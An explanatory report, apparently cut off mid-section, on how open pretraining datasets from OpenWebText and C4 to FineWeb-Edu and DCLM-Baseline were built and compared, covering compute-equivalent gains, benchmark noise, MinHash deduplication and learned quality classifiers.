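# What open pretraining datasets from C4 to Nemotron-CC show about the returns to data-curation research

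## How can a dataset's quality be counted in compute?

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A token is a word or part of one, on average about three quarters of an English word. The model learns to predict tokens in pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training. It processes a very large body of text in batches, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it would give a higher probability to the tokens that actually came next. Later stages train it to follow instructions or reason at length.

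Most pretraining text comes from the web, and most public datasets start from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) reports that the archive holds more than 250 billion pages collected since 2007. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2020) found that most of the text extracted from it was menus, error messages, gibberish and repeated passages rather than natural language. Curation turns this material into a training set by extracting the text from the page code, filtering out bad pages, removing copies (deduplication), mixing in other sources such as books or code and, more recently, having a language model rewrite documents. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (Penedo, Malartic and colleagues, 2023) describes a pipeline for English text that discards nearly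 90% of the documents it starts with.

*The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) points out that companies often guard their curation methods as trade secrets. Outsiders can therefore see what curation yields mainly from public datasets.

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in a training run. The usual approximation is C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model reads. The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter per token to make a prediction, and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters.

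*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes DataComp for Language Models (DCLM), a public testbed for comparing datasets. Its smallest standard run trains a model with 412 million parameters on 8.2 billion tokens, so its training compute C is 6 × (4.12 × 10⁸) × (8.2 × 10⁹), or about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. That takes 26 hours on a single H100, an NVIDIA data-centre chip. The largest standard run, with 6.9 billion parameters and 276 billion tokens, needs 1.1 × 10²² FLOP and 7,300 H100-hours.

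Li and colleagues built the DCLM testbed to isolate the effect of the data. Researchers who reported a better score from a new dataset had often also changed the architecture, the settings or the amount of compute, so nobody could tell which change had improved the score. DCLM fixes the training recipe at each scale and varies only the data.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Even a clean comparison of datasets yields only a difference in score, and five points on a test of school knowledge need not reflect the same improvement as five points on a test of common sense. The compute needed to reach a given score provides a common unit. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) used this measure for image recognition and found that by 2019 a network needed 44 times less training compute to match AlexNet, a landmark image classifier, than AlexNet had needed in 2012.

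*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "compute-equivalent gain" for techniques applied after pretraining, but the same procedure works for datasets. A model is trained on the new data with compute C, and C′ is the estimated compute at which a model trained on the old data would reach the same score. The gain is C′/C.

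On a graph of score against the logarithm of compute, each dataset's scores form a rising curve, and the gain from one dataset to another is the horizontal distance between their curves. Equal distances on a logarithmic axis represent equal ratios, so the gain can be stated as a factor of compute. The invented scores below compare an old dataset with three possible replacements, with each replacement's gain over the old data in brackets.

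| Training compute (FLOP) | Old data | New data, parallel curve | New data, steeper curve | New data, flatter curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 20 | 30 (10×) | 30 (10×) | 30 (10×) |
| 10²⁰ | 30 | 40 (10×) | 50 (100×) | 35 (about 3×) |
| 10²¹ | 40 | 50 (10×) | 70 (1,000×) | 40 (1×) |

With the old data, the score rises 10 points for every tenfold increase in compute. The replacement with the parallel curve starts higher and improves at the same rate, so its compute gain is 10x at every scale. With the steeper curve, the replacement scores 50 at 10²⁰ FLOP, which the old data would reach only at 10²² FLOP, so the gain there is 100x. With the flatter curve, the advantage shrinks to nothing at 10²¹ FLOP, and the old data is better beyond that. All three replacements score the same at 10¹⁹ FLOP, so testing only at that scale can't distinguish them.

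In symbols, let the old data score a₁ + b₁ log C and the new data a₂ + b₂ log C. Setting the two scores equal gives

log(gain) = (a₂ − a₁)/b₁ + (b₂/b₁ − 1) log C.

The second term disappears only if the curves are parallel (b₁ = b₂). Otherwise the gain depends on compute, and a single figure means little without the scale at which it was measured. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) formalize this distinction in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They also fix the compute of the old method, whereas Davidson and colleagues fix that of the new one. The choice makes no difference for parallel curves, but for the steeper curve above, "the gain at 10²⁰" is 100 if 10²⁰ is the budget of the new run and 10 if it is the budget of the old.

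Real curves can diverge. When Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, with the older LSTM, the Transformer's advantage was 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance and 29-fold at a better one. The ranking of two datasets can also reverse during training. In *Ultra-FineWeb*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained models on FineWeb and on FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb that a classifier had picked for educational value. The model trained on the subset scored higher on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, after 8 billion tokens, but after 380 billion the model trained on the full dataset scored higher on that test and two others. Straight lines are also a simplification for benchmark scores, which start at the level of guessing and cannot pass 100%.

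Davidson and colleagues caution that a gain of 5 on one benchmark does not make a new method as useful overall as five times the compute, since extra compute tends to help broadly and a particular method may not. The measure also leaves out the compute used to make the data. Wang and colleagues estimate that scoring 15 trillion tokens with a classifier built on a language model takes about 6,000 H100 hours, not far short of DCLM's largest standard training run. A developer only has to do this once and can use the result to train many models, so the omission matters little for a big training programme but a good deal for a single small model.

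### Why benchmarks, and what they cost in noise

Held-out loss, a model's prediction error on text it has not seen, works well for comparing two architectures trained on the same data because it is smooth and shows small differences clearly. It is misleading for comparing two datasets if each model is tested on text from its own dataset, because some text is easier to predict. A model trained and tested on cookie notices, for example, would have a very low loss but be useless. Even a perfect model would have some error, since text is never fully predictable, and Gundlach and colleagues note that this irreducible loss differs between datasets. The published estimates they collect range from 1.68 to 2.01, though part of that range comes from the fitting. Testing both models on a third text doesn't solve the problem, because it favors the dataset that most resembles that text.

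Researchers therefore compare datasets by benchmark scores. One common benchmark is MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional knowledge on which guessing earns 25%. Another is CORE, which Li and colleagues assembled from 22 tasks that give a fairly steady signal even for small models. CORE rescales each task so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 100, then averages the results. Rescaling removes the credit a model would get for guessing, but it doesn't help distinguish models that score near the guessing level. In DCLM's tests of quality filters on models with 6.9 billion parameters and 138 billion training tokens, MMLU scores ranged from 24% to 29%. The curves are almost flat near the guessing level, so the horizontal distance between them is nearly meaningless.

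Benchmark scores also vary when the dataset stays the same. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, tracked models of about a billion parameters over the last 30 saved versions of a training run and found that accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, varied within a range of 1.7 percentage points. They also trained 20 such models that differed only in their random starting values or in the order of the data, and found that benchmarks with more of one of these kinds of noise tended to have more of the others.

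In DCLM's results, the CORE score of models trained on C4, an early public dataset, rose from 23.7 to 34.2 as compute grew about 24-fold. That is roughly 8 points per tenfold increase, so one point corresponds to about a third more compute, and an error of two points could make two equally good datasets appear to differ by a factor of 1.8 in compute. CORE averages 22 tasks, so it should fluctuate less than ARC Challenge alone, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that they could not sufficiently explore variation between runs. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues trained two models on different random samples of each version of their data and averaged the scores.

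Noise matters relative to the differences between datasets. Heineman and colleagues examined 25 corpora and measured how often the ranking from small models, of 60 to 750 million parameters, agreed with the ranking at one billion. The ratio of the spread of scores between corpora to the noise predicted this agreement with a correlation of 0.79, while neither predicted it well alone. HellaSwag has little noise, but the corpora score close together on it, while ARC Challenge separates them more widely but fluctuates more. It helps to average several late versions of a model, and to replace the count of correct answers with a finer measure based on the probabilities the model assigns, which restores some of the smoothness of loss.

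### Returns to research

A compute-equivalent gain measures what research produced, but not how much effort it took. The returns to research, r, relate the two. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, defines r for AI software as a whole so that each doubling of cumulative research effort multiplies compute efficiency by 2ʳ. Each doubling of effort therefore doubles efficiency if r is 1 and quadruples it if r is 2.

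A field can improve quickly and still have low returns. Suppose that over three years data research quadruples efficiency while its cumulative effort grows sixteenfold. Efficiency has doubled twice and effort has doubled four times, so r = 0.5. Suppose that over the same period optimizer research, which improves the procedure for adjusting parameters, doubles efficiency while its cumulative effort also doubles, so r = 1. Data research would have improved efficiency faster but gained less from each proportional increase in effort. Estimating r therefore requires a measure of effort, and headcount alone is not enough because experiments also take compute. The team behind FineWeb, for example, trained more than 70 models to test its choices, using about 80,000 H100 hours.

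The value of r matters to a dispute about whether automated AI research would speed itself up. If AI systems do the research, better software makes them more capable or lets more copies run on the same hardware, and the added research capacity improves the software further. In the simplest model of this loop, annual research effort is proportional to efficiency, and each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. Doublings therefore get faster if r is above 1 and slower if it is below 1. The factor is about 0.7 for r = 2 and 2 for r = 0.5. Published estimates of r for AI software fall on both sides of 1.

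Data matters in this dispute because Epoch AI thinks better data may account for most of the measured progress in software. Epoch AI also argues that some of the largest gains from architecture appear only when training uses a lot of compute, so automated researchers could not achieve them without more hardware. Improvements in data might not require more hardware, although they too could depend on scale.

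### The main public datasets

The series starts in 2019 with *OpenWebText* (Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, 2020), an open copy of the unpublished web dataset used to train OpenAI's GPT-2. It is 38 GB, according to the *Open Web Text Corpus* page. Google then released C4, which was followed by *The Pile* (2021), a deliberately varied collection. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024), near the end of the series, was built partly from text that a language model had rewritten.

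Dataset sizes are only roughly comparable. Published token counts for the same dataset differ, in part because tokenizers split text differently. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) reports 156 billion tokens for C4, Soldaini and colleagues report 175 billion, and the RefinedWeb paper reports about 360 billion. Many datasets also contain near-copies. Su and colleagues estimate that only about 1 trillion of DCLM-Baseline's 3.8 trillion tokens are unique, and 0.2 trillion of FineWeb-Edu's 1.3 trillion.

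| Date | Dataset | Maker | Size | Main novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenWebText | Brown University | 38 GB of text | Pages linked from Reddit |
| October 2019 | C4 | Google | 156 billion tokens | Hand-written cleaning rules for Common Crawl |
| January 2021 | The Pile | EleutherAI | 825 GiB of text | Mixture of 22 sources |
| June 2023 | RefinedWeb | Technology Innovation Institute and LightOn | 5 trillion tokens, 600 billion of them public | Web text alone, with strict deduplication |
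| 2024 | Dolma | Allen Institute for AI | 3 trillion tokens | Documented mixture from six sources, with open tools |
| June 2024 | FineWeb | Hugging Face | 15 trillion tokens | Training tests behind each filtering step |
| June 2024 | FineWeb-Edu | Hugging Face | 1.3 trillion tokens | Classifier for educational value |
| June 2024 | DCLM-Baseline | DCLM, a group from 23 institutions | 3.8 trillion tokens | Simple classifier that keeps the top tenth of documents |
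| December 2024 | Nemotron-CC | NVIDIA | 6.3 trillion tokens, 1.9 trillion of them synthetic | Several classifiers combined, plus rephrasing |
| May 2025 | Ultra-FineWeb | ModelBest and Tsinghua University | About 1 trillion English and 120 billion Chinese tokens | Classifier examples chosen by training tests |

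## How were C4, The Pile and RefinedWeb made?

Between 2019 and 2023, the makers of public datasets cleaned web text mostly with handwritten rules, such as dropping any page with fewer than five sentences. They disagreed about whether cleaned web pages were enough or a good training set also needed books, scientific papers and code.

### OpenWebText

WebText, the private GPT-2 dataset that OpenWebText copies, consisted of pages that Reddit users had linked to. According to OpenWebText2's *WebText Background*, OpenAI took the links in all posts up to December 2017 with a score of at least 3 (upvotes minus downvotes), so the votes served as a free judgment of quality. OpenAI also left out Wikipedia and removed duplicates by a method it didn't disclose.

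According to *Open Web Text Corpus*, Gokaslan and colleagues gathered links from an archive of Reddit posts, downloaded the pages, extracted the text and used a small classifier to discard non-English pages. They then removed near-copies and any page shorter than 128 tokens.

Selecting pages through Reddit links can't supply much text, because most web pages never appear on Reddit. When Raffel and colleagues took one month of cleaned Common Crawl text and kept only the pages on OpenWebText's list, about 2 GB remained. A full year of crawls gave them only 17 GB.

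### C4

C4 replaced the votes with rules that a computer could apply to any page. Raffel and colleagues started from the April 2019 crawl, using the plain text that Common Crawl itself extracts from each page, and applied these rules:

- Keep a line only if it has at least three words and ends in a full stop, exclamation mark, question mark or closing quotation mark.
- Drop a page if it has fewer than five sentences.
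- Drop a page if it contains any word on a public list of obscene words.
- Drop any line containing the word "Javascript", because many pages carry a warning to turn it on.
- Drop a page if it contains "lorem ipsum" filler text or a curly bracket, which is common in code but not in prose.
- Where the same three sentences in a row occur more than once in the dataset, keep one copy.
- Drop a page unless a language detector gives at least a 99% probability that it is English.

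With the language rule alone, the crawl yielded 6.1 TB of text. The other rules cut this to 745 GB, about an eighth. These rules are imprecise. The bracket rule removes pages about programming along with stray code, and Penedo and colleagues, who later built RefinedWeb, found that lists of banned words can easily block medical and legal pages.

To test the rules, Raffel and colleagues trained a separate 220-million-parameter model on about 34 billion tokens from each of several datasets, then trained each model further on each test task. The model trained on C4 beat the one trained on the unfiltered text on all seven of their measures. On SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, the C4 model scored 71.4 and the unfiltered one scored 68.0.

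Yet the 17 GB of Reddit-linked pages also scored 71.4, and a 20 GB combination of Wikipedia and books scored 73.2. Almost all of the combination's advantage came from one reading test, MultiRC, on which the share of exactly correct answers rose from 26% to 51%. Fiction is the largest source of MultiRC's passages, and the books also supplied fiction. A dataset can therefore raise an average score by resembling one of the tests.

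C4's main advantage was its size. Training on 34 billion tokens from a small dataset means repeating the same text many times. Raffel and colleagues found little harm from 64 repetitions of a truncated C4, but with 1,024 the SuperGLUE score fell to 64.8, and the unusually low training loss suggested that the model was memorizing the text. Small, clean datasets were good enough for their experiments, but much longer training runs would have repeated them too many times.

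### The Pile

EleutherAI, the research group behind The Pile, bet on variety. *The Pile* argues that large models can pick up a new field from a fairly small amount of text, so adding many small, good sources should broaden what a model knows. Its 22 sources fall roughly into these groups:

| Type of text | Main sources | Share of the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | Common Crawl, Reddit-linked pages | 28% |
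| Research | PubMed Central, arXiv, PubMed abstracts | 27% |
| Books | Books3, Project Gutenberg | 15% |
| Code and technical discussion | GitHub, Stack Exchange | 14% |
| Law and patents | US court opinions, US patent backgrounds | 10% |
| Other | Film subtitles, Wikipedia, mathematics problems | 6% |

Each source's share of The Pile reflects the makers' judgment of its quality as well as its size. One pass through The Pile includes Wikipedia three times and PubMed Central twice, but the Common Crawl portion only once. Another source, Books3, came from a private file-sharing site, and Soldaini and colleagues later left it out of Dolma because it was at the centre of copyright lawsuits.

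EleutherAI tested the mixture by training three models of 1.3 billion parameters, each on a 40 GB sample from a different source: The Pile, unfiltered English Common Crawl, and CC-100, a version of Common Crawl filtered by resemblance to Wikipedia. The main measure was bits per byte, a form of held-out loss that doesn't depend on how the tokenizer splits the text. EleutherAI also compared the models on the standard tests WikiText, which measures prediction error on Wikipedia articles, and LAMBADA, which measures how well a model predicts the last word of a passage.

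| Training data | Bits per byte on The Pile's held-out text (lower is better) | WikiText error, as perplexity (lower is better) | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 0.94 | 5.6 | 50.1% |
| CC-100 | 1.33 | 8.3 | 49.7% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl | 1.13 | 11.8 | 43.8% |

The first two columns favor The Pile because its training text comes from the same sources as the test text, including Wikipedia. Its advantage was largest on specialized material. On GitHub code, for example, the model trained on it scored 0.56 bits per byte, against 0.93 for unfiltered Common Crawl, while on ordinary web pages the three models had similar scores. On LAMBADA, where it has no such advantage, The Pile was level with CC-100. The experiment, which didn't include C4, shows that a model learns specialized fields better when its training data includes them, but offers little evidence of better general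 ability.

EleutherAI was surprised that a model trained on CC-100 did worse on The Pile's held-out text than one trained on unfiltered Common Crawl, even though it did better on the two standard tests. This was probably because CC-100's filter removed pages that were very unlike Wikipedia, and much useful variety with them.

### RefinedWeb

By 2023, research on scaling suggested that a model of GPT-3's size, 175 billion parameters, should be trained on at least 3.5 trillion tokens, about ten times what C4 or The Pile contained. Hand-picked sources couldn't supply that much text, since each needs its own processing and yields a limited amount. Penedo and colleagues therefore tried to get all their text from the web. They excluded Wikipedia, arXiv, GitHub and other sites that supply The Pile, so that nobody could attribute RefinedWeb's results to those sources.

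Their pipeline has six main steps:

1. **Filter addresses.** A list of 4.6 million domains and a score based on words in the address exclude pornography, gambling, fraud and similar sites.
2. **Extract the text again.** A program called trafilatura takes the main text from the original page code. Penedo and colleagues avoided Common Crawl's own plain text because it includes menus and advertisements.
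3. **Identify the language.** After this step, 48% of the original documents remain.
4. **Remove repetitive and unnatural pages.** These rules come from DeepMind, which had published them with its language model Gopher but kept the dataset private. They remove pages with too many repeated lines, paragraphs or word sequences, and pages with an abnormal length or too many symbols per word.
5. **Clean individual lines.** Further rules delete leftovers such as "3 likes" or "sign-in", and drop the whole page if the affected lines hold more than 5% of its words. After this step, 23% of the documents remain.
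6. **Remove duplicates.** This roughly halves the data again.

RefinedWeb's pipeline uses no machine-learned filter except the language detector, because Penedo and colleagues worried that a quality classifier would add unwanted biases. Most later datasets do use machine-learned quality filters.

### How MinHash finds near-copies

RefinedWeb contains about 10 billion documents, which form some 5 × 10¹⁹ pairs, far too many to compare one by one. A method called MinHash reduces each document to a list of numbers that a computer can match cheaply. Consider two notices that differ in one word:

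- A: the shop is open every day from nine to five
- B: the shop is open every day from ten to five

Each notice contains eight overlapping three-word sequences ("the shop is", "shop is open" and so on). The notices share five of these, and each has three that the other lacks, which makes 11 different sequences in total. Their similarity is the shared fraction, 5/11, or about 0.45.

MinHash estimates this fraction with a hash function, which turns each sequence into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same sequence. It keeps only the smallest number for each document. If the smallest of all 11 numbers belongs to "shop is open", which is in both notices, the numbers kept for the two notices match, but if it belongs to "from ten to", which is only in B, they differ. Each of the 11 sequences, five of which are in both notices, is equally likely to have the smallest number,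 so the probability of a match is 5/11, the same as the similarity. Repeating this with many hash functions and counting how often the numbers match gives a good estimate.

Penedo and colleagues used sequences of five tokens and 9,000 hash functions, and divided the resulting numbers into 450 buckets of 20. Two documents count as copies if all 20 numbers match in at least one bucket, which a computer can check by looking up each bucket in an index. If the similarity is s, a given bucket matches with probability s²⁰, and the probability that at least one does is

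P = 1 − (1 − s²⁰)⁴⁵⁰.

| Similarity (s) | Probability of detection (P) |
|---|---|
| 0.45 | less than 0.01% |
| 0.6 | 2% |
| 0.7 | 30% |
| 0.8 | 99.5% |
| 0.9 | almost 100% |

The buckets therefore work almost like a similarity cutoff. MinHash would keep both short notices. But in a page of 1,000 words, changing one word affects only five of the 996 five-word sequences, so the similarity is 0.99 and MinHash would almost certainly catch the copy.

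The Pile used only 10 hash functions to detect copies, and Penedo and colleagues found that such loose settings removed fewer copies and produced worse models. Li and colleagues later got a detection curve similar to theirs with 1,395 hash functions, in 93 buckets of 15, using a fraction of the computation.

MinHash misses passages that recur inside otherwise different pages, such as a legal disclaimer. RefinedWeb therefore also used a second method, which takes the stretches of text that begin at every possible starting point and sorts them alphabetically. This puts identical passages next to each other. The method then cuts any passage of more than 50 tokens that exactly matches another.

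### How much deduplication helps

In small tests with one-billion-parameter models, Penedo and colleagues measured an average score on three tasks of 43.5 without deduplication, 46.6 with MinHash alone, 47.2 with exact matching alone and 47.1 with both. Exact matching alone did about as well as both together, but it is hard to run on trillions of tokens. Running MinHash first leaves it less text to process.

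Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in DCLM. CORE rose from 24.7 without deduplication to 25.6 with MinHash and 26.6 with exact matching, though they consider the difference between the two methods to be within the normal variation between runs. For their own dataset they chose a Bloom filter, which needs fewer computing resources and keeps a compact record of the word sequences it has already processed. Their version removes a paragraph or document if more than 80% of its sequences are in the record.

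Small settings in this tool had large effects. With a minimum passage length of 5 tokens instead of 13, the filter deleted short list items that recur across many pages, such as "1 stick of butter" in recipes. In models of 6.9 billion parameters, CORE was almost the same with the 5-token minimum (44.5) as with the 13-token one (45.3), but MMLU rose from 32.5% to 44.3% with the longer minimum. The two datasets also differed in how many separately deduplicated parts they had, so the minimum length may not explain the whole gap.

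More deduplication is not always better. Li and colleagues deduplicated DCLM-Baseline in 100 separate parts, so copies in different parts survived. They estimate that running MinHash on the whole dataset would remove 85% of its documents, yet models trained on DCLM-Baseline did very well. Perhaps only pages copied a great many times do much harm, or perhaps people copy good pages more often, so strict deduplication discards a lot of good text.

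### Can web text match a hand-picked mixture?

Penedo and colleagues compared RefinedWeb with C4, The Pile and two versions of OSCAR, another public dataset made from Common Crawl. For each dataset, they trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 27 billion tokens and a 3-billion-parameter model on 60 billion tokens, using the same training recipe. The scores are average accuracy on six tasks, mostly common-sense and science questions, with no worked examples in the prompt.

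| Training data | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| OSCAR, 2022 version | 52.7% | 55.9% |
| OSCAR, 2021 version | 55.0% | 59.1% |
| The Pile | 53.4% | 57.9% |
| C4 | 55.7% | 59.6% |
| RefinedWeb, before filtering | 52.7% | 57.4% |
| RefinedWeb, filtered but not deduplicated | 54.3% | 58.2% |
| RefinedWeb, final | 56.2% | 59.8% |

RefinedWeb beat The Pile by 2.8 and 1.9 points. It beat C4 by only 0.5 and 0.2 points, which could easily be noise, since Penedo and colleagues couldn't afford to repeat their runs. When they put C4 through their own filters and deduplication, the smaller model scored 56.4%, slightly more than it did with RefinedWeb. On this evidence, RefinedWeb's text was about as good as C4's, but there was roughly 14 times as much of it. RefinedWeb had a clearer lead over C4 in DCLM's later tests.

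Penedo and colleagues also tested their filters and their deduplication separately on the older datasets. Deduplication raised every dataset's score, by amounts ranging from 0.2 points for C4, which had few copies left, to 2.9 points for the 2022 version of OSCAR, which lost 61% of its text. The filters raised the scores of C4 and The Pile but lowered the score of the 2022 OSCAR by 0.4 points. Deduplication added 1.1 points for The Pile, whereas the developers of Pythia, a family of open models trained on The Pile, had reported little benefit. Penedo and colleagues suggest that copies may do less harm in hand-picked text than in web text, and note that they removed 45% of The Pile while the Pythia team removed 30%.

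The larger test used models of 1.3 and 7.5 billion parameters trained on 350 billion tokens. RefinedWeb models beat public models trained on The Pile, including a 1.3-billion-parameter control that Penedo and colleagues trained. The RefinedWeb models also matched GPT-3 models of similar size under the same test setup, although OpenAI's published scores for GPT-3 were higher. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on a private mixture that included books and Wikipedia, so this result was strong evidence against the belief that a good model needed more than web text.

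That conclusion depends on what the tests measure, however, because a model trained only on web text can do well enough on common-sense questions and still be poor at predicting court opinions or code. In the small deduplication experiments, a model trained on The Pile scored 43.7 on the tasks and a model trained on RefinedWeb scored 47.1. On The Pile's own held-out text, the Pile model did better, with 0.88 bits per byte against 1.05 (lower is better). Soldaini and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on 150 billion tokens from each of six datasets and measured prediction error across hundreds of kinds of text, sampled equally. The Pile and their own mixture, Dolma, did best, while C4, RefinedWeb and a third web-only dataset did worst.

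### Dolma

RefinedWeb's makers released only part of their dataset and did not release the software that produced it. Soldaini and colleagues released all of Dolma, along with its tools and a record of the experiments behind their main choices. About 81% of Dolma's tokens come from web pages and 13% from code. The rest come from Reddit posts, scientific papers, public-domain books and Wikipedia.

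The experiments, again on models of 1.2 billion parameters, also tested the older rules. C4's punctuation rule, which Dolma applies to paragraphs, did better alone than either C4's full set of rules or Gopher's full set. Combining it with all of Gopher's rules worked best. Much of C4's list seems to have been unnecessary or even harmful.

In another experiment, a strict filter for toxic content removed 29% to 35% of the text and generally gave better models than a loose one that removed 5% to 7%. Soldaini and colleagues nevertheless chose the loose filter, because the strict one would have left them short of their target number of tokens. They could have started from more of Common Crawl, and planned to do so in later versions.

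### Later tests of extraction and mixing

Both Dolma and C4 used the plain text that Common Crawl provides. To measure how much this hurt model performance, Li and colleagues extracted text from the same kind of web pages in three ways, applied RefinedWeb's filters to each version, and trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on 28.8 billion tokens.

| Text extraction | Average tokens per page | CORE | Average over all 53 DCLM tasks |
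|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl's own text | 2,824 | 20.7 | 12.2 |
| resiliparse | 1,329 | 24.1 | 13.4 |
| trafilatura | 1,179 | 24.5 | 12.5 |

Common Crawl's version of a page is more than twice as long, and most of the excess is clutter. In one example from Li and colleagues, a short newspaper list of flea markets is surrounded by dozens of menu entries, such as "Crossword" and "Terms of Sale". Removing such clutter raised CORE by 3.4 to 3.8 points. On C4's curve, the same gain would take roughly three times the compute. The gain on the full set of 53 tasks was much smaller, especially for trafilatura. Li and colleagues chose resiliparse because it performed about as well as trafilatura and ran eight times faster.

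They also tested whether adding curated sources to web data helps, which the Pile and RefinedWeb papers disagree on. At the same model size, they replaced a third of each web dataset with Wikipedia, books, Stack Exchange, arXiv and GitHub.

| Web dataset | CORE, web only | CORE, with a third from other sources | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 23.7 | 25.9 | +2.2 |
| RedPajama's Common Crawl portion | 24.0 | 25.7 | +1.7 |
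| RefinedWeb | 25.1 | 26.5 | +1.4 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 31.1 | 29.9 | −1.2 |

RedPajama is an open reproduction of the training data for Meta's first Llama model. Its hand-picked sources helped less when they were added to better web text. They still improved results with RefinedWeb but worsened them with DCLM-Baseline. This suggests that DCLM-Baseline's classifier made these sources unnecessary, at least for the abilities that CORE measures, while RefinedWeb's rule-based cleaning did not.

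The loss of 1.2 points is not large compared with the noise, since DCLM-Baseline alone scored anywhere from 30.2 to 31.7 across Li and colleagues' experiments at this size. But when Li and colleagues used the same classifier to select the best documents from Wikipedia, books, arXiv and GitHub before adding them, none of the four raised the score. Models trained on DCLM-Baseline were weaker at code and mathematics, though, and the team added specialized datasets for both when training its final model.

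## What did classifiers and machine rewriting add from 2024 on?

Handwritten rules can filter out broken pages, but they can't measure how useful a page is. A page of celebrity gossip and a clear explanation of photosynthesis both have full sentences and normal punctuation, so both usually pass the rules of C4 and RefinedWeb. From 2024, public dataset developers increasingly used machine-learned models instead, first classifiers to choose which pages to keep and then language models to rewrite them.

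### FineWeb's tests of deduplication and rules

FineWeb came close to the limit of what the older approach could achieve. Guilherme Penedo, who was first author on the RefinedWeb paper, led the project at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets. For each decision, Penedo and colleagues trained 1.71-billion-parameter models that differed only in their data, usually on 28 billion tokens, and compared their average scores on eight benchmarks. They chose benchmarks on which scores varied little between random samples of the same data, rose steadily during training and exceeded chance even for small models.

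Common Crawl publishes its archive in snapshots, each from a separate crawl, and many pages appear in several of them. The team first used MinHash to remove near-copies across all 96 snapshots. They started with the newest, so they dropped a page from an older snapshot if a newer one contained a near-copy. This removed up to 90% of the data in the oldest snapshots and left 4 trillion tokens. Models trained on the result did little better than models trained without deduplication, and much worse than models trained on RefinedWeb.

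To find out why, the team examined a snapshot from 2013. They trained one model on the 31 billion tokens that had survived and another on 171 billion tokens of the discarded text, after removing only the copies within that snapshot. The discarded text gave the better model, and the surviving text contained more advertisements, keyword lists and bad formatting. Good pages probably stay online longer and reappear in later snapshots, so the surviving text came mostly from pages that soon vanished.

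Removing copies only within each snapshot left 20 trillion tokens, and models trained on these matched RefinedWeb. Penedo and colleagues suggest that most of the benefit of deduplication comes from pages with hundreds of thousands of copies, and that removing pages with fewer than about 100 copies can do harm. This would help explain why DCLM-Baseline works well despite its many near-copies. The MinHash settings also needed little compute. With 112 hash functions in 14 buckets of 8, MinHash catches 77% of pairs with a similarity of 0.75, about as many as with RefinedWeb's 9,000 functions, although the cutoff is less sharp.

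Models trained on C4 still did better on HellaSwag, so the FineWeb team tested C4's rules one at a time. The punctuation rule helped more than any other single rule but removed about 30% of the tokens. All the other rules together helped even more and removed only about 7%, so FineWeb uses those instead.

The team then looked for new rules by comparing statistics. They had two versions of the 2013 snapshot, one clearly better than the other, and measured more than 50 properties of the documents in each. Where the two versions differed, they set a threshold, which gave 16 candidate rules. The three that did best in training tests drop a page if:

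- at most 12% of its lines end in punctuation,
- at least 10% of its characters are in duplicated lines, or
- at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters.

Together these rules removed 22% of the tokens and raised the average score by about 1%. Applying a single learned filter to the finished FineWeb then raised the score by about 2% more.

### FineWeb-Edu: copying a language model's grades

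FineWeb-Edu's learned filter scores how educational a page is. Meta had used similar filters on Llama 3's private training data, and Microsoft on Phi-3's, but nobody had publicly studied their effect on web data at large scale.

Penedo and colleagues first had the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 grade 460,000 FineWeb pages from 0 to 5. They prompted it to consider one criterion at a time and add up the points, which worked better than asking for a single overall grade. They also told it to focus on grade-school and middle-school knowledge, because it might otherwise have favored highly technical pages such as research paper abstracts.

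Grading all 15 trillion tokens this way would have taken far too much compute. At two operations per parameter per token, it would take about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 190 times the compute of DCLM's largest standard training run. The team therefore trained a much smaller model to copy the grades. An existing embedding model turns each page into a list of numbers that represents its content, and a linear formula converts those numbers into a grade. The team fitted the formula on 410,000 of the graded pages and checked it on the other 50,000.

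FineWeb-Edu keeps pages with a grade of at least 3, which hold about 9% of FineWeb's tokens. On the check pages, the small classifier's choices had an F1 score of 82% against Llama's. F1 is high only if the classifier picks most of the pages Llama graded 3 or more and few others. The cutoff of 3 was a compromise between scores on knowledge tests and scores on tests such as HellaSwag.

The filter changed the mix of subjects as well as the quality. FineWeb-Edu has relatively more text on education, history and politics, and less on business, entertainment and travel. Models trained on it predicted Wikipedia, academic papers and code better than models trained on FineWeb, but predicted ordinary web pages and forum posts less well. Accuracy on ARC's science questions rose from 46% to 57%.

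Other developers have reused the procedure with different graders. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the makers of a Japanese language model used an open-source grader because they found Llama's license restrictions incompatible with their own policy. They then scored all 24.5 billion documents in FineWeb.

### DCLM-Baseline: learning from examples of good answers

DCLM-Baseline's filter is trained on two sets of text, one of good examples and one of ordinary web pages, so training it doesn't require graded pages. It scores each new page by how closely the page resembles the good examples.

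The classifier is fastText, a simple and very fast program. It looks up a list of numbers for each word and each pair of neighboring words in a document, averages these lists, and converts the average into a probability that the document belongs with the good examples. It uses almost no information about word order, so it can detect vocabulary and phrasing but can't check an argument or a fact.

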